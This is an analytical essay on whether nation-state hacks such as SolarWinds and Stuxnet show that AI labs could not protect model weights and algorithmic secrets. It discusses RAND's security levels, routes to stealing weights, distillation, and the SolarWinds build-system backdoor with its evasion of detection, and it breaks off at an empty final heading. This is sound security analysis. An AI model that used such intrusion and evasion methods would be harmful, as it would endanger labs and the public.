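# Do SolarWinds, Stuxnet and similar state hacks show that AI labs could not resist a nation-state?

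## What is the argument, and what terms does it rest on?

AI labs are the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their most valuable possessions are computer files and ideas, which an intruder can copy. Since about 2019, writers in the AI safety community (a loose network of researchers and funders who worry about catastrophic outcomes from AI) have argued that no lab could keep its work from a government that badly wanted it. They cite well-known government hacks, including SolarWinds, in which Russian intelligence hid malicious code in an update to widely used network software, and Stuxnet, a program that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. They reason that if Microsoft, American government departments and the Iranian nuclear programme could not stop such attackers, a young software company has little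 chance.

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. States have broken into organisations that defended themselves well.
2. AI labs defend themselves no better than those organisations did.
3. States will come to want what the labs hold.
4. So a lab would lose to a state that made it a priority.

States have broken into defended organisations, and few people dispute this. The Congressional Research Service's report *Cybersecurity* lists 44 campaigns against American targets between 2012 and 2024 that the federal government attributed to attackers working for states. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American policy research institute RAND names Google, Microsoft, several American intelligence agencies and the Iranian nuclear programme among the victims that had invested heavily in security.

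The claim that labs defend themselves no better is a comparison, and it can go out of date whenever a lab improves its security. The claim about what states will want is a forecast. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft set of security requirements written with input from lab staff, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) expect states to be most interested in AI that can do AI research by itself. Such a system could speed up its own improvement, so other states would want either to have it or to deny it to rivals. The conclusion in step 4 does not need this forecast, because it is only about what would happen if a state made a lab a priority. Someone who claims that a lab *will* lose also has to show that a state will make it a priority.

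### Three conclusions of different strength

People who accept these steps come away with quite different beliefs:

- (a) Labs, with the defences they have now, would lose.
- (b) No private company could resist, whatever it spent.
- (c) No organisation of any kind could resist, governments included.

Supporting the claim about labs as they are now requires knowing how labs protect themselves and finding organisations with similar protection that similar attackers have breached. A break-in at one large, competent technology firm is some evidence for the claim, but a test in which hired attackers obtained a lab's most valuable files would be stronger evidence.

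To show that no amount of spending would let a private company resist a state, one has to name something the company needs that money cannot buy. A list of rich victims is not enough, because any of them could have spent more or accepted more inconvenience. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, tries to name such a thing. It argues that protection against top-priority state attacks takes measures "far beyond what private firms can provide", partly because only governments have the necessary legal powers and capabilities. It also argues that firms lack the incentive to pay, since the benefits of better security go mostly to the rest of society. The incentive argument explains well why a company would not protect itself, but it leaves open whether a company that did pay could succeed. Thiergart and colleagues also treat the matter of powers as unsettled, listing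 as an open question whether a company can vet its own staff well enough or needs the government's help.

Evidence for the claim about all organisations would have to show the best defenders anywhere failing to protect the systems they guarded most closely, not just their email or personnel files. Even a long list of such failures would not rule out exceptions, and one secret that a government kept from a rival's best efforts for as long as it mattered would refute the claim. Outsiders have trouble finding such successes, and many of the failures too. National security experts told RAND that the public never learned of the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about.

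All of this reasoning uses past cases to estimate how a new one will go. The set of past cases used is called the *reference class*. An insurer pricing fire cover for a wooden house looks at fires in wooden houses, and would get a different price by looking at houses in general. Similarly, an AI lab could be compared with software companies that states have attacked or with facilities built to hold nuclear secrets, and the two classes could give very different odds of the lab resisting a state.

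### What a lab holds

*Model weights* are the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained AI model. Anyone with the file and enough suitable hardware can run the model without the lab's restrictions or monitoring. RAND cites an estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, compared with less than half a cent for running a model of that kind on a thousand tokens (fragments of words). A thief also needs to know the model's architecture, meaning how the numbers fit together, but RAND thinks it might be possible to infer this from the weights.

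*Algorithmic secrets* are unpublished methods and code for training better models, small enough to fit in a document or a person's memory. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival that learned the technique before it was published could have improved every language model it trained from then on, though it would not have gained a finished model to run. The study's category is somewhat wider and includes training systems with tens of thousands of lines of code, which nobody could memorise. A stolen method is worth much less to a thief without the chips, data and engineers to apply it.

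*Exfiltration* is copying data out of a network without authorisation. An intruder who can open a file on a lab's server has not yet exfiltrated it. This difference matters for weights because the file for a leading model runs to terabytes. One terabyte takes about nine days to pass through a connection limited to 10 megabits a second, while a ten-page text document takes a fraction of a second. Thiergart and colleagues therefore propose a physical limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold weights, though this would do almost nothing to protect an algorithmic secret.

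*Distillation* is training a model on the outputs of another, which copies abilities without copying weights. A customer might put many questions to a lab's model and train a smaller model on the answers. This requires no break-in, although a break-in can help. RAND gives the case of an attacker who uses an employee's stolen login to reset the limit on how much a customer may ask. A lab could guard its weights perfectly and still lose a good part of their value through distillation.

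### How attackers get in

An organisation's *attack surface* is all the points (machines, software, suppliers, people, buildings) through which an attacker can reach it. For a lab, this includes a researcher's laptop in a café and the contractor who maintains the data centre's cooling. RAND counted 38 routes to a lab's weights, in nine categories that run from out-of-date software to bribery, blackmail and armed break-in. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues counted 44 for algorithmic secrets, which can also leak through conversation or a glance at a screen. RAND stresses that strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another, so a lab with flawless software can still lose its weights to an employee who takes a bribe.

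A *zero-day* is a software flaw that the vendor does not know about or has not yet fixed when attackers use it. Installing updates promptly stops a lot of ordinary crime but not zero-day attacks, because no update exists yet. Stuxnet used at least four zero-days. RAND reports market prices between $10,000 and $2.5 million for one zero-day. An earlier RAND study estimated a median of five years between an exploit developer finding a zero-day and an outsider detecting it.

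A *zero-click exploit* is an attack that takes over a device without its user doing anything, such as tapping a link or opening an attachment. NSO Group, an Israeli firm that sells the Pegasus spyware to governments, had one that let its clients infect an iPhone through Apple's iMessage without the owner noticing. Training staff to spot suspicious messages does not protect them from such attacks.

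A *supply-chain attack* reaches a target by first compromising a product or supplier that the target trusts. SolarWinds is the famous example. A more ordinary one is the theft of customer data from the American retailer Target, where the attackers first broke into its heating and air-conditioning contractor and used that company's access to enter Target's network.

An *air gap* is the physical separation of a network from the internet and other networks. For example, a room of computers might have no outside connection, so staff carry data in on disks. The disks and staff still cross the gap, and RAND includes digital access to air-gapped networks among the routes of attack it lists.

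### What the attacker wants

Spying, theft and sabotage have different aims. A spy takes information to learn something, such as what a ministry plans to do, and at an AI lab might read executives' email to learn when the next model is due. A thief copies something to use it, such as an engine design or a model's weights. A saboteur damages or alters something, as Stuxnet did with the centrifuges, and at a lab might corrupt a training run so that the model fails or misbehaves later.

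The difference between spying, theft and sabotage affects how much a past case can show. A spy often gains something useful from the first mailbox they get into. A thief who is after weights needs one particular, very large file, and a saboteur needs to be able to change things, usually without anyone noticing. So a successful spying operation is fairly weak evidence that the same attackers could have taken a lab's weights. The defences differ too. Thiergart and colleagues base their construction rules for a secure building on whether the owner is worried only about stolen weights and encryption keys, or also about sabotage and algorithmic secrets.

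Attackers also break into some organisations only to get to others, as when they reached Target through its heating contractor. An attacker who needs a route can try many suppliers and use the weakest, whereas one who wants a particular lab's weights has to breach that lab or somebody it trusts. A case in which the victim was only a route therefore shows that state hackers found some way in among many candidates, and is weaker evidence of their chances against one organisation chosen in advance. A lab can be either the target or a route, since other companies build its models into their own systems.

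### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

Most writers on the subject now rate the strength of attackers and defences on the scale that RAND published in 2024. It has five categories of attacker, OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity"), and five security levels for protecting model weights, SL1 to SL5. The levels are cumulative, and each is meant to stop the attacker category of the same number. RAND developed them in consultation with 32 experts from government, the security industry and the labs.

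| Attacker | People, time and money, at most | Typical case | Matching level, with some of its measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some training, several days, $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1: two-step login, standard commercial security products |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | SL2: weights on servers only, outside security reviews |
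| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider | Criminal syndicates, disgruntled employees | SL3: staff use weights through software that hinders copying, two independent layers of defence |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, with state support | Leading state hacking groups | SL4: hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion, with state support | The few operations a leading state ranks highest | SL5: weights on a fully isolated network except in production use, eight independent layers |

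An OC5 operation is roughly the work of 1,000 specialists over several years, with a budget of up to $1 billion. Their skills are years ahead of anything publicly known. They can also use their government's legal cover, its ability to intercept communications, and the infrastructure and access it has built up over decades. In the argument about labs, a *top-tier state* is one of the few governments with the most capable intelligence services, acting on one of its highest priorities. An example would be a government that put its best thousand people on a single lab for three years.

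The categories describe operations, and one country can mount several kinds. RAND estimates that the leading nations can each run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, while OC5 covers only a handful. Evidence that a state was behind a break-in therefore doesn't show that it was an OC5 operation. This can support the pessimist's argument, because a victim that fell to a routine operation would presumably have fallen to a top-priority one. But it also means that surviving routine state attacks is only weak evidence that a lab could withstand OC5.

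What "resist" can mean depends on how the security levels are worded. RAND defines SL4 as a system that can *likely* stop *most* standard operations by leading states, and SL5 as one for which someone could *plausibly claim* that it stops most top-priority operations. So even a lab at SL5 might fail to stop some of them, and the risk grows with repeated attempts. If each operation had a one in ten chance of success, and ten independent operations went ahead over the years, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some algorithmic secrets give an advantage for only weeks and others for years, so a defence that only delays a thief may be good enough for the first kind but useless for the second.

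A lab can also protect different assets at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built a parallel set of levels for algorithmic secrets, and imagine a company that protects its weights at level 4 and its secrets at level 2.

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from the national security community. The experts it consulted largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker. If they are right, the claim that no private company could resist is false. Others thought that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

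## Who made the argument, and which operations did they cite?

By 2024, when RAND's experts split over whether anything could seriously hinder a top-tier state, the AI safety community had been debating the same question for five years. Its writers mostly agreed that labs with ordinary defences would lose, but disagreed about whether an extraordinary effort could change that. Many of the operations they cited are relevant only to whether ordinary defences would fail.

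In the earliest of these texts, from 2019, Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on risks from AI, urged people who wanted to prevent global catastrophes to consider careers in information security. This advice makes sense only if defenders can achieve something, so it fits the claim that labs are vulnerable now much better than the claim that nobody can resist a nation-state.

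Muehlhauser also shared a list of high-stakes breaches that later writers drew on. In one entry, Chinese hackers targeted more than 100 American drone companies, including major defence contractors, between 2011 and 2013 and stole designs. This is good evidence that states will hack for technology they want. It is weaker evidence about any single company's chances of resisting, because hackers with a hundred targets can take what they need from whichever ones are careless.

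### Ladish and Heim's three cases

Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on security at the AI lab Anthropic, and Lennart Heim of the Centre for the Governance of AI made the fullest early version of the argument in May 2022. They expected the most capable state hackers to target anyone building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what a human mind can. They also thought most attempts to secure similarly complex systems had failed, even when the stakes were high, and cited the Manhattan Project as their example.

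Much of their case rests on the size of the attack surface rather than on past operations. The paper that introduced GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had 31 authors, each with a laptop and some access to the model. The core of the Linux operating system, one component among many, has more than 20 million lines of code. The laptops, the operating system, browser plug-ins and the cloud company's settings can all contain flaws.

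For past operations they turned to a section headed "Reference Class Failures", where they described three recent cases:

- **Pegasus.** NSO Group's zero-click exploit gave its users full control of a victim's iPhone. Ladish and Heim noted that it cost states millions of dollars to buy, and that its users had spied on human rights activists.
- **Twitter, 2020.** Hackers manipulated a small number of employees into giving up their logins, reached Twitter's internal tools, and took over the accounts of Elon Musk, Bill Gates and other prominent people.
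- **Nvidia, 2022.** A group called Lapsus$ stole files from the company that designs most of the chips used to train AI, probably by similar trickery.

Of the examples Ladish and Heim cited, only Pegasus is a state-grade tool. They themselves thought teenagers had probably carried out the Twitter breach, and saw early signs that teenagers had also hacked Nvidia. A Florida teenager had pleaded guilty to the Twitter breach in 2021, and a London court found in 2023 that teenagers in Lapsus$ had hacked Nvidia.

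If teenagers could break into Twitter and Nvidia, a state certainly could break into companies with similar defences. Ladish and Heim wrote that good security practices could have mitigated both attacks, or at least made them much more expensive. The attacks therefore support the claim that labs with weak defences would lose to a state, but they give almost no support to the claim that a private company would lose whatever it spent.

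Their post doesn't cite SolarWinds or the Exchange attacks, in which Chinese hackers broke into tens of thousands of Microsoft email servers. When it appeared, SolarWinds had been public knowledge for seventeen months and the Exchange attacks for fourteen. The operations now associated with the argument were first cited for it late, and the Exchange attacks have hardly been cited for it at all.

### What their readers said

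The comments under the post discuss the stronger claims better than the post does. One reader thought that small and medium-sized technology companies, and even the technology giants, could not stop a motivated attacker linked to a permanent member of the UN Security Council (America, Britain, China, France or Russia). One of the two authors agreed about ordinary companies, but thought that success was possible with "significant (extraordinary) effort", though he said this "remains to be seen".

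In another reply an author called the matter an open question. He proposed treating the claim that defenders can secure a given kind of system with a given amount of resources as an "untested hypothesis", and looking for ways to test it. The answer mattered to him because many AI safety plans assume that a careful developer can keep a dangerous model to itself.

"Untested" was accurate, because none of the three cases involved a company losing the one thing it had gone to extraordinary lengths to protect. Pegasus comes closest, since Apple spends heavily on the iPhone's security. But a phone, unlike a store of model weights, has to accept messages from strangers.

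Other readers were more pessimistic, for reasons that had little to do with famous hacks. One thought labs could learn to defend against most attackers, but saw no way to stop the best-resourced states from stealing at least the source code, because an insider or a supplier could always provide a route. This reader expected governments would have to restrain each other by treaty or by the threat of retaliation. Source code is small, so the worry applies more to algorithmic secrets than to weights.

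A reader who had worked at two of the largest American technology companies argued that stopping a state probably takes state-level help, noting that even the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) had never fully managed to keep out moles. The reader also gave the most concrete account of what resistance would involve. The company would design, make and run its own hardware. It would write its own software and prove mathematically that it behaved as intended. Nobody would have full control of any machine, and every change would need approval from more people than the largest number of moles the company feared it might have. The reader's former employers had done some of this, writing much of the low-level software on their machines and inspecting finished hardware, but they trusted the chipmakers Intel and AMD. On this account, a company might be able to get strong protection, but the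 expense and delay would be ruinous.

One reader accepted that state attacks are extremely hard to stop but doubted that this mattered much, since only a small share of the ideas that spread between AI researchers did so through espionage. That was a fair point about algorithmic secrets in 2022, when labs still published much of their work. It was weaker for model weights, which labs were already starting to withhold.

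### Two interviews with security specialists

Nova DasSarma, Anthropic's lead systems architect, discussed the same problem in June 2022 on the podcast of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The host, Rob Wiblin, suggested that nobody had a reliable way to stop a very advanced and well-funded adversary from stealing data. She said that this was "kind of right", and described a zero-click attack on Apple's iMessage by a state she would not name. The attackers built a working computer out of the features of an image-compression format, which is the technique used in the Pegasus exploit. Pegasus, a tool made by a company, was therefore both her main example and Ladish and Heim's only state-grade example.

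When Wiblin asked DasSarma about the Nvidia theft, she raised the question of whether the company could have prevented it and answered "probably not", given its size. Ladish and Heim, however, thought better security practices would have helped. Both views could be right if better practices would have stopped these teenagers but a more determined group would have got in later. In that case, the theft is evidence only about the teenagers. DasSarma also doubted that the thieves had gained much, because a rival would still need chip factories and first-rate engineers, and Nvidia would have moved on by the time the rival had copied its designs.

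She said that if she and her colleagues produced AGI "in our kitchen" that day, somebody would steal it. She added that with longer timelines, a lab could build systems robust against such attacks, using software that its engineers had proved correct. When Wiblin proposed that we should expect thieves to get anything sufficiently valuable, she called this a good expectation to have but said it might not be what actually happens. She would not put the odds above 50% that someone would steal a particular piece of software from her own non-profit within a year.

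Security engineers routinely assume that the attacker will succeed, because the assumption leads to better designs. People who quote them as predicting that the attacker will succeed mistake this design assumption for a forecast. DasSarma's remark about the kitchen was a judgement about labs in 2022, and she allowed that a private company could do better.

Wiblin suggested two possible counterexamples to DasSarma. The first was the set of master keys behind the internet's address system, which are kept in a guarded vault that several keyholders must open together. DasSarma knew of no theft, but said that the keys are tiny and their owners seldom need them, whereas most valuable data has to be in use. The second was the NSA's own network. She credited its security record to the staff who inspect its traffic and to the government's power to arrest intruders. That record is worse than the conversation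 implied, since Edward Snowden, a contractor, took a large collection of the agency's documents in 2013.

The first long discussion of SolarWinds in this literature came in 2024, when Rodriguez and Harris published *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, an interview with the researcher who led RAND's work on model weights. Luisa Rodriguez asked Nevo for the most sophisticated or surprising breach he was free to discuss. He chose SolarWinds, in which the intruders planted a backdoor in 18,000 organisations and used it against more than 200 they had picked. He considered the breach famous but not very rare.

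Nevo thought that defenders could have prevented each specific attack, including SolarWinds, but that the number of different attacks makes defence difficult. He warned against being "overly fatalistic", because each improvement in defence raises the resources an attacker needs and so reduces the number of possible attackers.

He also disagreed with both extremes among RAND's experts. He thought the known cases had clearly refuted the optimists who trusted standard industry practice. He thought the most extreme pessimists were slightly overstating their case, because countries have sometimes wanted information and failed to get it, though he gave no examples. If he is right, some organisations can resist a nation-state, but he was very uncertain whether a private company could do so while still getting its work done.

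Two of his arguments do not depend on any list of break-ins. One is that intelligence agencies have been decades ahead of everyone else, so they can do more than known attacks show. His example was differential cryptanalysis, a code-breaking method that academics discovered in the late 1980s. IBM later disclosed that its researchers had known of it since the mid-1970s and had discussed it with the NSA.

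The other argument is a calculation about insiders. Suppose 50 employees can read the weights, and the chief executive is 98% sure of each of them. If their loyalties are independent, the chance that all 50 are trustworthy is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so there is about a 64% chance that at least one is not. Nevo made up the 98% figure, and the result depends heavily on it. The calculation also supports limiting access, because with five people the chance that at least one is untrustworthy drops to about 10%.

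Most policy writing takes a similar view. RAND concluded that adequate security would take far more investment than labs were on track to make. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a community post, put most labs at SL2 or SL3 and called SL5 achievable with perhaps five years of research and a partnership with government. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, went furthest in describing what attackers can do. It wrote in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* that foreign attackers frequently breach even high-security government systems. The claim that nobody can resist would need that premise, but IAPS used it to argue for better defences.

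### Aschenbrenner's chapter

Leopold Aschenbrenner's version of the argument reached the widest audience. In June 2024 he published Situational Awareness, an essay series with a chapter on security called "Lock Down the Labs". OpenAI had just fired him, according to The Free Press.

Aschenbrenner, drawing on what he had seen, was scathing about the labs' security at the time, comparing it to that of a "random startup". He wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important algorithmic secrets, with almost no background checks. He thought Google DeepMind probably had the best protection because of Google's infrastructure, yet it rated itself at level 0 on a scale where level 4 would give a lab a chance against the most capable states. He also quoted the investor Marc Andreessen, who said he assumed China was getting nightly downloads of everything American labs did, but the passage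 contains no evidence for this. Aschenbrenner predicted that labs would leak the key breakthroughs behind AGI to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, meaning by the middle of 2026.

He thought private companies could probably resist ordinary economic espionage if they adopted the habits of secretive hedge funds. Employees of trading firms had told him they could give away their firm's whole advantage in an hour's conversation, yet those firms keep their edge. But he thought companies would need government help to resist a Chinese effort with AGI as its top priority. He cited Microsoft's repeated losses to state hackers, and an unnamed security expert who estimated that China would probably still get the weights even after a complete private crash programme. The same expert thought that something like a government project could reduce the chance of theft to less than 10%.

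Aschenbrenner accepted that no private company could resist a top-tier state alone, but he rejected the idea that nobody could. He warned against fatalism because China was probably not yet making its greatest effort, and labs needed only to stay ahead of the effort it was making. His evidence for the limits of private defence is thin. He cites one company's bad record and one anonymous estimate, and argues that only a government can vet staff intensively and threaten leakers with prison.

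Aschenbrenner used the Manhattan Project for the opposite purpose to Ladish and Heim, who cited it as a failure of secrecy. He told the story of Enrico Fermi, who measured in 1940 how well graphite would work in a reactor and, after much persuasion from his fellow physicist Leo Szilard, did not publish the result. German physicists made a wrong measurement of their own, had nothing to check it against, and turned to heavy water, which set their programme back badly. Both readings are correct, since the project kept one crucial result from Germany but lost bomb designs to Soviet spies. But Fermi kept his result secret by not publishing it, and nothing in the story suggests that German agents were looking for it. The story shows how valuable one small secret can be, but not that its owners could have protected it from a determined thief.

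### Checking the list of feats

Early in the chapter, Aschenbrenner lists fourteen things that "nation-states (or less advanced actors)" have done in ordinary times, based only on what is public. The list has probably done more than any other passage to make the argument memorable. He doesn't name the operations, so the table below pairs each item with the best-known case that fits his description.

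| Feat | Closest known case | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Hack any iPhone or Mac with only a phone number | Pegasus | State operations, using a company's tool |
| Get inside an air-gapped atomic weapons programme | Stuxnet | State operation |
| Modify Google's source code | The Chinese break-in that Google disclosed in 2010 | State operation |
| Find dozens of zero-days a year, which take seven years on average to detect | Industry counts and a RAND study | Statistics about all kinds of attacker |
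| Send targeted fake messages to staff of major technology companies | Many, including Chinese, Russian and criminal campaigns | State operations and crime |
| Record the keystrokes of employees | Probably the 2022 breach of LastPass, a password manager | Crime, on the public record |
| Insert trapdoors in encryption schemes | A random-number standard that the NSA promoted | State operation, according to leaked documents |
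| Steal information through electromagnetic emissions or vibration | Cold War eavesdropping, and later university experiments | Mostly laboratory demonstration |
| Learn a password or a player's place in a video game from a computer's noise | University experiments | Laboratory demonstration |
| Get direct access to systems such as nuclear power plants | Russian intrusions at American energy companies | State operation |
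| Take 22 million security clearance files | The US Office of Personnel Management, 2014–15 | State operation |
| Expose 110 million customers' financial details through heating and cooling systems | Target, 2013 | Crime |
| Compromise hardware supply chains at large scale | Bloomberg's 2018 story about Supermicro servers | Disputed report |
| Slip malicious code into software updates | SolarWinds | State operation |

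By this count, seven of the fourteen items on the list are state operations. Two are crimes, two are mainly laboratory work, one is a report that the companies involved deny, and two are general statements that cite no single operation. Aschenbrenner's phrase about "less advanced actors" covers the crimes, but a reader who takes the whole list as a record of what intelligence agencies have done will count about twice as much evidence as it contains.

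Several items also overstate the cases behind them. Reports on the 2010 break-in at Google describe access that would have let the intruders alter source code, but don't show that they did. The nuclear plant intrusions that American officials described reached office networks but not the reactor controls.

The Target example is the least accurate. The thieves stole a contractor's login and did not plant anything in a heating system. The 110 million figure combines about 40 million payment card numbers with 70 million records of names and contact details. The thieves broke into a retailer to get card numbers they could sell.

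The hardware claim would matter most to a lab if true, since a chip with a hidden entrance defeats most software defences. Bloomberg reported in 2018 that Chinese agents had planted tiny chips on server boards made by Supermicro, an American company. *We’re living in a cyberpunk world (2018)*, a blog post, quotes the story at length and includes both sides of the dispute. Three senior insiders at Apple told the reporters that the company had found such chips in 2015, and Apple replied that it had never found any. Amazon and Supermicro also rejected the story, and nobody has yet shown one of the chips in public. Documents that Snowden leaked are better evidence that states attack hardware. They describe the NSA intercepting network equipment in the mail and tampering with it, though they concern selected deliveries and not whole supply chains.

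The item on zero-days joins two unrelated figures. Google Cloud counted 81 zero-days that attackers had used in 2021 and 55 in 2022, so "dozens" is right, but the count combines use by criminals and spies and includes only zero-days that defenders had caught. The seven-year figure comes from the earlier RAND study of zero-days, which found that flaws in a collection of unused or rarely used exploits stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years. That average doesn't measure how long attackers go unnoticed once they start using an exploit.

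Laboratory demonstrations show that an attack is physically possible, but not whether anyone has managed it against a guarded target. Nevo described an experiment in which software on a phone identified a password from the sound of someone typing it on a nearby computer, but an attacker would first have to get into a phone on the target's desk. He also told Rodriguez about a $180 USB cable that hides a device for controlling the computer it plugs into, but when she asked, he did not know whether anyone had used one in a real attack. For AI labs, the gap between demonstrations and real attacks may be smaller than usual. IAPS judges that today's AI chips are probably poorly defended against attackers who measure their emissions, and that outsiders can hardly check this because the designs are secret.

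Aschenbrenner ends his list with spies, blackmail and special forces. He cites no cases of these, saying that they happen at large scale but less publicly. That may well be true, and these methods would also give a lab the most reason to worry about a state rather than a criminal gang. The items he could document best are nearly all computer break-ins. Among those, SolarWinds has one of the fullest public records because its victims included security companies that published what they found.

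## What did the SolarWinds compromise show about attacks through a supplier?

SolarWinds is a Texas company with about 3,000 employees that makes software for managing computer networks. One of its products, Orion, monitors an organisation's machines from the inside, and many American government departments used it. In 2020 hackers hid a backdoor (a secret way into a system) in Orion's updates and used it to enter government departments and technology companies, including FireEye, a security firm that investigates break-ins. The American and British governments formally attributed the campaign on 15 April 2021 (Ashdown, 2021). *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (GAO, 2022), a report by the American government's audit office, identifies the attacker as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the SVR.

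### From the supplier's network to its customers

The hackers were inside SolarWinds' network by January 2019, more than a year before they sent a backdoor to any customer. In May 2021 the company still did not know how they had got in. SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* gives three likely routes: a zero-day in another firm's product, guessed passwords, or a message that tricked an employee. For at least nine months the hackers used stolen logins to study the company's software development systems, and they got into some employees' email.

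In October 2019 the attackers slipped harmless code into Orion to test whether it would reach the finished product, and nobody at SolarWinds noticed. In February 2020 they began inserting the real backdoor, which investigators later named SUNBURST.

A software firm keeps its source code, the code its programmers write, in a central store, and an automated build system turns it into the finished program. SolarWinds missed the backdoor because the hackers put a tool on the build system that added it while the system was assembling Orion. They didn't change the stored source code, so a programmer who reread it would have found nothing wrong.

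SolarWinds then released the compromised software as an official update. Updates normally carry a digital signature, which proves that they come from the vendor but does not reveal tampering that happened before the vendor signed them. Ramakrishna (2021), who became the company's chief executive that January, after the attack, conceded in *Written Testimony of Sudhakar Ramakrishna* that code signing had "proven to be inadequate".

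The tainted updates were available from late March to early June 2020. Customers who followed the usual advice to install updates installed the backdoor themselves. The backdoor then stayed inactive for about two weeks according to GAO, or 11 days according to Kevin Mandia, FireEye's chief executive. Mandia told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence at its *Open Hearing* (2021) that the delay made it hard for anyone who noticed odd traffic to connect it with an update from 11 days earlier.

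The backdoor also disguised its messages as normal SolarWinds traffic and tried to shut down any of nearly 50 security products it found. Its operators used servers in the United States, where the NSA is not allowed to monitor domestic networks. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the senators that the hackers seemed to have realized this made detection less likely.

### From one server to a victim's email

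Once active, the backdoor collected information about the surrounding network and sent it to the hackers, who usually decided not to go further. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that a person had controlled every intrusion by hand, which limits how many victims even a large team can handle.

In the networks they chose, the hackers first went after logins and keys. When an employee signs in, the company's login server can issue a signed token that an outside service, such as Microsoft's cloud email, accepts as proof of identity. Dark Reading's *FireEye's Mandia* reports that at FireEye the hackers took the certificates for signing these tokens, probably to reach particular email accounts. Anyone with the certificates can make a valid token for any employee without knowing a password or receiving a code on a phone. George Kurtz, chief executive of the security firm CrowdStrike, told the senators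 that this technique had been publicly documented since 2017.

After that, the hackers' logins to the email service looked like those of ordinary employees, most of whom were working from home because of the pandemic. Mandia said this was why the attack was so hard to find. He also said the hackers were unusually restrained. Intruders often steal an administrator's account that opens everything, like a hotel's master key, but these hackers took the trouble to get a separate key for each room they wanted. They searched for particular people and keywords, and at FireEye they mainly wanted staff who worked with the government.

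### How many victims were there?

The most quoted figure, 18,000, is SolarWinds' count of customers that downloaded an affected version. The company complained that journalists had mistaken it for the number of customers hacked. Some of the 18,000 never installed the update. Others put it on servers with no internet access, where the backdoor could not contact its operators. Among the rest, a sample of internet address lookups suggested that only a very small proportion contacted the server the hackers used for follow-up work. SolarWinds concluded that the hackers had broken into fewer than 100 customers through the backdoor, or less than 0.6% of those that downloaded an affected version.

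The government's count is close to SolarWinds' own estimate, which the company had an obvious interest in keeping low. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki* (2021), the national security official Anne Neuberger said that the hackers had compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. That is slightly above SolarWinds' ceiling, perhaps because the hackers did not always use Orion. At the Senate hearing, the committee's chairman, Mark Warner, cited a Wall Street Journal report that they had reached as many as 30% of their victims by other means. If that share applies to the government's total of roughly 109, the hackers reached about 76 victims through Orion, which fits SolarWinds' estimate. This figure is rough because the 30% is approximate.

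Microsoft's figure of about 60 is lower because it covers only customers the company could see being attacked when the hackers reached its cloud services. Smith said 82% of them were outside government. He thought the hackers had broken into some of these firms to reach better-defended agencies that had given the firms access to their networks.

Nevo's figure of more than 200 exploited organisations is about twice the official one. It may come from early press coverage, since initial reports put the number above 250, according to SecurityWeek's *SolarWinds Shares More Information on Cyberattack Impact, Initial Access Vector*. He also says the hackers had about 14 months of undetected access to the victims, but that is the time from the rehearsal in October 2019 to the discovery in December 2020. No customer could have received the backdoor before late March 2020, so customers were exposed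 through Orion for less than nine months. SolarWinds itself had intruders for nearly two years.

These corrections matter to the argument about labs because the 18,000 figure shows only how many organizations one supplier can expose at once. Only the hundred or so that the hackers went on to enter show what they did inside, and the public knows the details of just a few of those cases.

### How FireEye found the intruders

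FireEye, a private security company, discovered the campaign after an alert about a phone. The American government had not found it, although it had the most to lose and spent billions of dollars on cybersecurity.

In late November 2020, FireEye's systems flagged that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia* (2021), given to the House of Representatives, explains that this often happens when a popular new phone comes out. But the company's staff checked and found that somebody other than the employee had registered the device.

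More than 100 FireEye employees then worked almost around the clock on the investigation. On 8 December the company announced that it had been hacked, apparently by a state, though it still did not know how the intruders had got in. When the investigators had exhausted nearly every other lead, the earliest trace of the break-in they had was on a server running Orion. They took the software apart and worked through more than a million lines of machine instructions until they found the backdoor, about 4,000 lines of malicious code. They told SolarWinds on 12 December and the next day published the means to detect it. FireEye, Microsoft and the internet company GoDaddy also used a feature of the backdoor's code to shut it down, but this did not remove the hackers from networks where they had already established themselves.

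By then, the hackers had been getting into FireEye's network for several months. Mandia told the senators that the hackers might spend three hours on the system and return a week later for a couple more.

Pessimists can fairly point out that FireEye, one of the companies best qualified to notice an intruder, took months to do so, and that Mandia says the other victims had no idea until somebody told them. Warner wondered whether the campaign would still be undiscovered without FireEye. Mandia thought others would have uncovered it eventually, because none of the government officials he called seemed surprised. They had noticed odd behaviour on some networks but had not found its cause.

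The discovery also shows that a defender can miss the initial break-in and still catch the intruder later. FireEye's simple check on new phones caught hackers who had evaded much more elaborate security products, but too late to stop them from stealing FireEye's tools. It might have caught them in time if they had needed several more months to reach what they wanted.

### What they took, and what nobody has shown they took

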